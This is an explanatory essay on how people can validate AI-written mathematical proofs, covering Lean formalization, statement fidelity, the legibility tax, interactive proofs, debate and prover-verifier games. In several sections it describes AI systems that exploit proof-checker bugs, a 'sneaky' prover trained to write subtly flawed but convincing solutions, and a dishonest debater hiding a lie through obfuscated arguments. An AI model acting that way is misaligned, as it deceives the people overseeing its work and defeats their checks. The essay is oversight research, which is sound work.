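# Keeping AI mathematics open to human validation, and what it costs in research speed

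## What it means for a human to validate an AI's proof

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", both in ordinary mathematical prose and in code that a computer can check. People accept many of these proofs without reading them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came out in November 2026 as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that volunteers had confirmed by machine within a day that the proof was correct, but its ideas still had to be explained.

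To validate a result is to accept it with good reason. The reason may be that one has read the proof, or that one has read the statement and trusts a machine's check of the rest. Validation involves three separate questions: whether the proved statement means what people take it to mean, whether every step is correct, and whether anybody understands why the result holds. A referee who works through a short paper more or less answers all three in one reading, which is probably why mathematicians seldom needed to separate them. A machine check settles only whether the steps are correct.

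### One small theorem in prose and in code

The idea of a proof that needs no understanding to check is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces it to David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". Anyone who can compare strings of symbols can check such a list. Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has tried to submit an article written that way. Mathematicians write prose, skip what their readers can fill in, and rely on those readers to object.

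Lean makes Hilbert's kind of proof practical. It is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Translating mathematics into such a language is called formalization. The manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's core, the kernel, as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Most users also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals.

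A very small theorem is enough to show the division of labour: the sum of two even numbers is even. Lecture notes from CUNY, the City University of New York, prove it in the usual way. An even number is twice some integer, so write *m* = 2*s* and *n* = 2*t*. Then *m* + *n* = 2*s* + 2*t* = 2(*s* + *t*), which is again twice an integer. Here is the same theorem in Lean, adapted from an introduction by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin:

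```
import Mathlib

theorem even_add_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm      -- m = s + s
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn      -- n = t + t
  exact ⟨s + t, by omega⟩   -- m + n = (s + t) + (s + t)
```

Everything before `by` at the end of the fourth line is the statement that, for any integers *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even. The rest is the proof. It extracts *s* and *t* from the two assumptions, gives *s* + *t* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and uses `omega`, an automatic routine, for the arithmetic. The kernel then checks every logical step that these commands generate, so a bug in `omega` could make the proof fail but could not make the kernel accept a false step.

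ZIB also gives a proof that Lean's own search command suggested. In slightly shorter notation, it replaces all three lines with one:

```
  exact Int.even_add.mpr ⟨fun _ => hn, fun _ => hm⟩
```

Lean's kernel accepts both a one-line proof that the sum of two even integers is even and a longer proof that writes each integer as a double and adds them. The one-line proof uses a theorem already in Mathlib, that a sum of two integers is even exactly when both are even or both are odd, so a reader learns little from it except that the result is true. The longer proof shows that two doubles add up to another double, and a reader can see at once that the same argument works for multiples of 7.

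Someone who trusts the kernel can skip both proofs, but still has to read the statement and know what `Even` means. In Mathlib, a number *n* is even if *n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*, which is the usual definition. If the file instead defined `Even` so that every integer counted as even, the theorem would look the same on the page and the kernel would accept a proof of it, but the result would be worthless.

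### Whether the statement is the right one

Statement fidelity is the match between the formal statement and the theorem people care about. No kernel can check it, because the intended theorem is in people's heads. The Lean reference manual says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

It is easy to misstate a theorem when formalizing it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalization, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. This statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

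That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the error. A misstatement is dangerous when it is true. If the formal version is a special case of the intended theorem, or an easier related theorem, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never said that it did).

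*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) argues that checking fidelity, meaning whether a formal statement matches the intended one, takes little reading, because the machine can check the proof and leave only the statement to the human. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement fits on a line, so comparing two versions of the statement takes far less work than auditing the proof. The Riemann hypothesis fits this picture well. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could suspect Loeffler and Stoll of adjusting the statement to suit one.

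Some theorems have long formal statements because they depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks and somebody has to supply. According to the Xena blog, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blog's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is evidence because a list with a wrong group in place of the right one would make the theorem false. But it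 doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The advice to check the statement is therefore sound, but following it can mean reading anywhere from one line to several thousand.

### Whether the steps are right, and whether anyone understands them

Formal proofs come close to settling correctness, but people still have to trust the checking software, and in 2026 there was some reason to worry about it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, which happened because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who has built a checker with its own correctness proof, had not seen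 a system do this unless asked to.

The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. It recommends that a person write the theorem statements in a separate, trusted file, with the proofs left blank. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted theorems and every definition they use match that file exactly, that the proofs assume no unapproved axioms, and that all the chosen kernels accept them. One would still have to trust Lean's logic, comparator itself, and the person who wrote the statements, and assume that the kernels don't all share a bug. Of these, the statements seem most likely to contain an error.

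A proof written in prose isn't checked by a proof assistant's kernel, and readers have lost a familiar warning sign of bad mathematics. Terence Tao told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation* that bad mathematicians used to write badly too, "but AI has broken that signal". Fluent, confident writing is no longer evidence that a proof is correct.

Understanding a proof is a stricter requirement than knowing it is correct, and human mathematics has not always met it. Kevin Buzzard, who promotes formalization, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, but nobody understands the whole. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, has depended since 1976 on computer programs that work through thousands of cases. Buzzard recalls that people were upset at first, and says it is now in the textbooks. These precedents don't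 quite cover AI-written proofs, which may have nobody who designed the argument or can answer for its parts. In a 20-author paper, somebody can answer for each part, and the mathematicians behind the four-colour proof designed the argument that their programs carried out.

### Why training on correct answers does not produce clear writing

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In mathematics the simplest grader looks only at the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this outcome reward as

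$$R(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 if the answer *y* to problem *x* is right and 0 otherwise. It is cheap and objective, and the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of training that uses it.

A reward based only on the final answer gives a lucid solution and a garbled one the same score if both are right. If garbled working reaches the right answer slightly more often, training will push the model towards it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening at OpenAI with models of the GPT-4 family and grade-school problems. As training on correctness went on, the solutions grew longer, used several methods at once for each problem, and became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

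Developers can reward the intermediate steps instead, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such rewards are harder to collect and easier for a model to game. For formal proofs, developers can also use the kernel to grade the work, since it checks every step. But this doesn't encourage clarity, because the kernel accepts both the one-line proof about even numbers and the three-line one.

### Legibility and checkability

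Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if people, or another trusted system, can follow it well enough to spot any error. Legibility comes in degrees, and they measured it by how accurately people judged solutions when given 45 seconds for each.

Checkability is the more formal notion, and it concerns a prover (the system that produces solutions) together with a verifier (the usually weaker system or person that judges them). Write $\pi(x)$ for the prover's solution to problem $x$, let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. In the version of Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a prover is checkable if some verifier has both of these properties:

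- Completeness: for every $x$, if $c(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ then $v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$. The verifier accepts every correct solution that the prover offers.
- Soundness: for every $x$ and every $z$, if $c(x,z) = 0$ then $v(x,z) = 0$. The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including one that an adversary wrote to fool it.

Either property is trivial to get alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound.

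Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also required the prover to get every problem right. Kim and Lee object that a model may fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. Their definition suits research mathematics better, because no system solves every problem and failing on one conjecture doesn't count against the proof of another. In both papers, however, "correct" means that the final answer matches the known one. A theorem to be proved has no hidden final answer, so for proofs "correct" has to mean that the steps are valid.

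Under that interpretation, the Lean kernel is a nearly ideal verifier. Its success shows that a proof can be checkable without being legible, since a machine can check a proof of several million lines that no person could follow.

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be checkable as well as correct. According to Kim and Lee's summary of an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the model trained for both solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%.

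These terms come from research on overseeing AI, where the worry is that people will have to judge work they could not have produced. Mathematics is a good place to study this problem because a proof assistant's kernel can check proofs, and the statements are often short. Miranda hopes to carry the method much further and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be formalized. That seems optimistic, given that merely stating the Hodge conjecture takes 10,000 lines.

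### Four costs

Besides reducing accuracy, validation requires extra computation and human hours, and it delays the use of results. Reducing one of these burdens often increases another.

Checking a formal proof by computer can take substantial computing power. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena post reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking by computer is still much faster than reading. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. A person reading one line every second, which is unrealistically fast, would need more than two working years for its 17 million lines.

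People used to do most of the work of formalization. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's system wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days. The theorems differ, so the ratio means little, but the work has plainly shifted from people to machines. The remaining human work is reading the statements and working out why the proofs succeed.

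The delay validation causes is separate from the hours of work it takes, since several people can split a long job and finish it in a week, while one busy referee can take months to finish a short one. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw, and the repair took another year, according to Live Science. The delay also depends on how someone wants to use the result. A mathematician who only needs to cite a theorem can start once the machine check is done and somebody competent has read the statement, but one who wants to use its method on another problem has to wait until somebody understands the proof.

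## Theory: how a weak checker can validate a strong prover

A checker can become sure that an answer is right without following the work that produced it. The simplest example is a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It concerns matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. Multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* means pairing each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, this schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications.

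Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims that *AB* = *C*, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right entry of *C* should be 50. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a vector *r* of zeros and ones, then compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which avoids recomputing the product *AB*. If *C* is *AB*, the two must agree. For *r* = (0, 1), *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the checker rejects *C*. For *r* = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), and the checker misses the error because *r* multiplies the column containing it by 0. Of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error and the other two miss it.

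A larger matrix does not improve the prover's chance of getting a wrong *C* accepted. Suppose *C* is wrong in row *i* and column *j*, and fix the coin tosses for every column except *j*. Changing the toss for column *j* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row *i* by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both times. Each round therefore catches a wrong *C* with probability at least 1/2, and the chance that 20 independent rounds all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰). A round takes about 3*n*² steps. For *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion multiplications for the schoolbook method.

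The test is complete, and it is sound except for a chance of error that the checker can make as small as desired. This holds whatever method the prover used, as long as the prover doesn't know the coin tosses beforehand. A prover who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of *C* with nonsense and still pass. Even when the checker accepts *C*, the test doesn't explain why its entries are what they are.

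### Interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a powerful prover questions, often chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. An honest prover can always get a true claim accepted, and the verifier rejects a false one with high probability, however much computing power the prover has. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) contrasts this with a traditional proof, which is a fixed text that anyone can check step by step.

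The sum-check protocol, a basic tool in this field, shows what the questions achieve. If we add up the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + *x* + *xy* over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1, we get 7. In this example, the prover claims the sum is 8.

1. The verifier asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 2 + 3*x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. To stay consistent with 8, the prover has to send a false one, such as 2 + 4*x*.
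2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value there. Here it gives 42 instead of 32.
3. The prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 42, and sends another false formula, such as 11 + 20*y*.
4. The verifier picks *y* = 5, for which this formula gives 111, works out directly that *g*(10, 5) = 61, and rejects.

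This saves no work with two variables, but with 100 variables the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of *g*.

The theorem IP = PSPACE takes the idea much further. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarizes it, if a computer can solve a problem with a polynomial amount of memory, then a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer by questioning a prover, even if finding the answer takes exponential time. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that in the original constructions even an honest prover needs a great deal of computing power, which limits their practical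 use.

A probabilistically checkable proof requires no conversation between prover and verifier. The prover writes out the proof in a special redundant format, and the verifier reads a few symbols at random. By the PCP theorem, any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time has an encoding for which reading three random bits is a meaningful test. The format makes a false proof look wrong in many places, so repeated sampling reduces the risk of missing an error, as repeated rounds do in Freivalds' test. The guarantee holds only if the prover fixes the text before the verifier chooses where to look. The prover must also do a lot of work. According to Thaler, naive implementations of such general-purpose protocols would have taken the prover trillions of years even for short computations. Researchers have since made them fast enough for some uses in cryptography.

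Thaler writes that a mathematician could in principle gain high confidence in a theorem by reading a few symbols of its proof. This is of limited use because the prover needs a fully formal proof to encode, and anyone who has one can run Lean's kernel over all of it. Sampling would save computer time, but the reader would still know only that the theorem was true.

Both theorems also need an exact definition of a correct answer. A formal proof has one, but only a person can judge whether a definition captures the intended idea or whether a prose argument is convincing. Theorists model that person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions and whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle. The sum-check example hints at why, because the verifier had to evaluate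 *g* at (10, 5) although the original question was only about zeros and ones. A formula has a value there, but a person who answers yes-or-no questions doesn't supply one.

### Debate between AI systems

Adding a second, competing prover gets around this obstacle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to win debates against each other in front of a human judge. Both systems state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system whose statements were truer and more useful.

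Their example of counting primes can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the two systems, claims that there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6. She has to split her count, and gives 4 up to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Bob, the other system, objects to the 3. Alice splits it into 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob objects to the 2. After two more splits, she has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to the figure that was split, and that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of 2*ⁿ* numbers, the debate takes *n* splits.

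If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that this result, unlike IP = PSPACE, remains true when the judge's opinions are a black box. The judge may also need to read very little. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate value of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge then looks up that value and the two values it was computed from. If the calculation has 2²⁰ (about a million) elementary operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 for the location Bob points to and three for the values.

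These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true number of primes in every half, which no real system could compute for a range of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems between people, and found a way of lying that is very hard to refute. *Debate update* (2020) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Its simplest example, slightly tidied here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody has published a feasible way to find its factors. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it is prime and offers two supporting claims. The first is that it has no factor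 between 1 and some number *X*, and the second is that it has none between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these must be false. If *X* is well chosen, Bob, the honest debater, can't tell which, because knowing would bring him closer to factoring the number. He picks one, Alice splits it again, and so on. When the judge checks a single small claim at the end, it is almost certainly true.

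The judge can't easily tell this from an honest debate about a long, correct argument, where one side also says that every step holds and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might learn to distrust arguments like the one in the factoring case, but they saw no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. Their evidence is informal, since they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to search it for a flaw, or when it would still hold despite a few mistakes.

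### Two replies to obfuscation

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), Alice must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can then go through every step, predict how a person would judge it, and point to a bad one. The human judge checks only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The trick in the factoring example fails because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible. But a true claim also fails if its only human-checkable justification is too long to write out.

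Mathematics is fairly well suited to this kind of checking because mathematicians already expect a written proof. If an AI system writes a complete proof, with every step small enough for the judge to check, it can't hide an error the way the dishonest physics debater did. But research papers normally skip many steps, and an AI-written paper may skip steps that only another AI system could fill in. If Bob objected to such a gap, Alice would have to expand it, which would lengthen the argument.

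*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that tries to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. Alice chooses one, states whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. Her rewards depend on the size of Bob's errors and on whether she identified their direction correctly. In every round but the last, the protocol measures those errors by comparing Bob's successive estimates with each other. The human judge is needed only in the last round, to decide a claim simple enough to judge directly.

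In the factoring example, suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a part where her claim is true and Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off. Her reward is small, and another round of obfuscation would earn her even less.

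An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug support its use. If two thirds of them do, then ρ = 4, however many studies there are. When an argument isn't stable enough, Bob can still defeat a false claim, but the protocol may reject a true one.

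A mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be. Suppose a theorem depends on ten lemmas, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two fail together. The proof then fails with probability 10%, so ρ is 10, the same as the number of lemmas. Prover-estimator debate is guaranteed to save work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it has little advantage over doubly-efficient debate for a proof in which every lemma is necessary. An earlier preprint also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, which three of its authors found and fixed in time for the July 2026 version.

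Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if changing a small fraction of the human judgements would not change the final answer. If the answer can tolerate 1% of the judgements being wrong, the verifier needs to check only on the order of 100 of them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the answer depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. They also allow the prover to consult an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula that sum-check can handle. (The prover-verifier games that Kirchner and colleagues used for training also have a single prover, but no such guarantee.) Some condition of this kind is necessary, because earlier work proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults a black box.

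The theory helps most with arguments that still hold when they contain a few errors. A theorem's proof usually doesn't, since one false step can ruin it. Formalization avoids this problem because people have to judge only the statement and its definitions. Debate could help them do that, with one system proposing a formal statement and another looking for a case where it differs from the intended theorem.

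### Whether a length limit would exclude theorems

None of these methods makes a proof easier to understand. Somebody still has to read it for that, and length makes reading harder. If mathematicians accepted only proofs of up to 1,000 pages, they would certainly exclude some theorems, because there are infinitely many theorems and only finitely many texts that short. This is a somewhat weak argument against a limit, since almost all of the excluded theorems would take over 1,000 pages just to state.

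Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 is more troubling, because it also applies to short statements. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can write a sentence *G* in its language that means "*G* has no proof from these axioms with fewer than a googolplex symbols". A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If *G* had such a proof, *G* would be false, and we could prove this from the same axioms by checking the proof. The axioms would then prove both *G* and its negation, so if they are consistent, *G* has no proof that short and is therefore true. *G* can still be proved from the axioms, by going through every text below that length and confirming that none is a proof of it, but any proof has at least a googolplex symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down.

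Yet the argument just given proves *G* in a few lines, because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Stronger axioms can make some proofs drastically shorter. A theorem whose proofs are all too long for the limit under one set of axioms may have a proof that fits easily under another, although any fixed set of this kind still has theorems with only long proofs.

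A limit on proof length that grows with the length of the statement also excludes some theorems that the axioms prove, as long as a computer can calculate the limit. If it excluded none, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every text up to that length as a possible proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s rules out such a program. The inference from Gödel's theorem therefore holds for both fixed and computable limits.

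### How much lemmas can shorten a proof

A lemma is an intermediate result that a proof establishes once and can then use repeatedly. Logicians use the word "cut" for the step that brings a lemma into a proof. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in pure logic can be rewritten without cuts, though the result is usually longer.

Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts*, give an example that is easy to picture with dominoes. The first domino falls, and whenever one falls, so does the next. The task is to prove that the domino 2²⁰ places further along falls. Without lemmas, the proof has to apply the rule 1,048,576 times. With lemmas, one first proves that whenever a domino falls, so does the one two places on. Using that lemma twice gives the same result for four places, using the new lemma twice gives it for eight, and so on. Twenty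 lemmas are enough, for a total of about 40 uses. (An axiom of induction would settle the matter for every domino at once, a small case of a stronger axiom shortening a proof.)

The saving here is exponential, but Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that it can be far larger. For some theorems, the proof length without lemmas grows like a tower of powers of 2, where each number is the exponent of 2 that gives the next: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an inference found by the philosopher George Boolos. Its proof takes a few pages with lemmas, but without them it would not fit in the physical universe.

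Aryal also looked at what lemmas do in practice, by measuring intermediate claims within the proofs in Mathlib. Some of these proofs would be between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times longer without them. These are enormous factors, though still far from Statman and Orevkov's worst case. A claim shortens a proof only if the author uses it more than once. If the claim's own proof has size *p* and the author uses it *u* times, then by Aryal's count it pays for itself when

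$$(u-1)\,p > u+1.$$

Stating a claim with a 10-step proof separately and using it three times saves 20 steps and adds 4, so the claim is worth stating. By this count, a claim used only once is never worth stating, yet 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used exactly once. Presumably their authors stated them to organize the argument, which suggests that the shortest version of a proof isn't always the easiest to read. Aryal's measure of realized compression, the share of the possible shortening that an author achieved, doesn't account for readability.

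Good lemmas can thus make a proof vastly shorter than one without lemmas. But AI-written proofs already contain lemmas, so the theorem doesn't imply that a proof of several million lines has a short version, nor does it show how to find one. Hetzl and colleagues built a program that invents lemmas for a proof that has none, and it achieved an exponential saving on one specially constructed series of proofs. But it could invent only lemmas of the simple form "for all *x*, such-and-such holds", and the larger savings need more complicated ones.

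Gödel's theorem and the results on lemmas don't show how often a mathematically interesting theorem lacks a readable proof. Logicians designed the examples in these results to have long proofs, and few mathematicians would have wanted to prove *G* for its own sake. Even if the only known proof of an interesting theorem is huge, a short one may exist that nobody has found.

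## Training experiments that reward checkable solutions

Freivalds' test, sum-check and debate specify in advance what the prover has to write. Ordinary prose solutions follow no such protocol, so developers have to train a language model to make its solutions checkable. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024, and the usual figures for the legibility tax come from their experiment.

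### The prover-verifier game

The experiment used grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. A large language model, the prover, was prompted either to be helpful and solve the problem correctly, or to be sneaky and write a solution that looked sound but had a subtle flaw leading to a wrong answer. A much smaller model, the verifier, read each problem and solution and scored how convincing the solution was. In the main run, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

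Training goes in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half not.
2. The prover practises both roles by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the final answer is right.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then go back to their starting state, and the new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round.

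Call a solution role-aligned if it is correct and the role is helpful, or incorrect and the role is sneaky. Write *r*(*v*, *q*) for the prover's reward, where *v* is the verifier's score and *q* is 1 for a role-aligned solution and 0 otherwise. The theory requires that

$$r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

So any role-aligned solution earns more than any other, and among role-aligned solutions the more convincing one earns more.

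The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. It compares the verifier's score for each of the helpful prover's solutions with the average score for that problem. A correct solution that scores above average gets the difference as its reward, an incorrect one that scores above average gets minus the difference, and any solution at or below average gets −1. For example, if the verifier scores four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. If only the solutions scoring 2 and 0 are correct, the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, so the correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than the incorrect but fairly convincing one.

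Kirchner and colleagues did this to make convincingness matter more than the role. They also tried a reward based on both conditions, but the sneaky prover did not become steadily slower at fooling the verifier. They guess that the two roles quickly settled into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style without having to find the mistakes.

In early rounds the sneaky prover's solutions had several obvious errors, but later solutions had subtler ones. One problem asked how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. The sneaky prover added up the areas correctly. Its only error was to write that 1,150/400 is 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounded up to four gallons and made each share $100.

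The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against it, and after the first round, none of them beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. The method worked only for some verifier sizes, however. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable. One prover, asked for the age of somebody's father, repeatedly offered to define some useful concepts and then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues admit that poor settings might explain both failures. If a verifier really can be too small relative to the prover, that matters for research mathematics, where the weak verifier is ultimately a person and the gap between person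 and prover may keep growing.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier first commits to a rule for scoring solutions, and the prover then picks its best response in each role. The players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium if neither could do better by changing strategy. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier is complete and sound. The reasoning is that if the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover would find and use it, and the verifier would have done better with a rule that rejected it.

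Kirchner and colleagues point out that the proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, while a real language model can represent only some of these functions. They also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

The equilibrium also doesn't require the prover to write readable solutions. The theorem doesn't limit the verifier's abilities, and "correct" refers only to the final answer. A verifier that solved every problem itself and compared answers would therefore be complete and sound, even if it ignored the prover's reasoning. In the experiment, the pressure to write readable solutions presumably came from using a verifier too small to solve the problems reliably on its own.

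### Human judges with 45 seconds per solution

To test whether people find the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave solutions to 75 paid trainers, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was valid. The trainers could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they got no feedback on their answers. One sample task asked for the total weight of a container and five animals, with most of the animals' weights given relative to one another. Each trainer worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. After dropping four trainers who did no better than guessing, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

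The trainers judged solutions from the model before training, from two stages of training on correctness alone, and from the helpful prover after each round of the game. Each trainer saw about as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. After the model was trained on correctness alone, the trainers judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round, and by the end its solutions were as easy to judge as those from the model before training.

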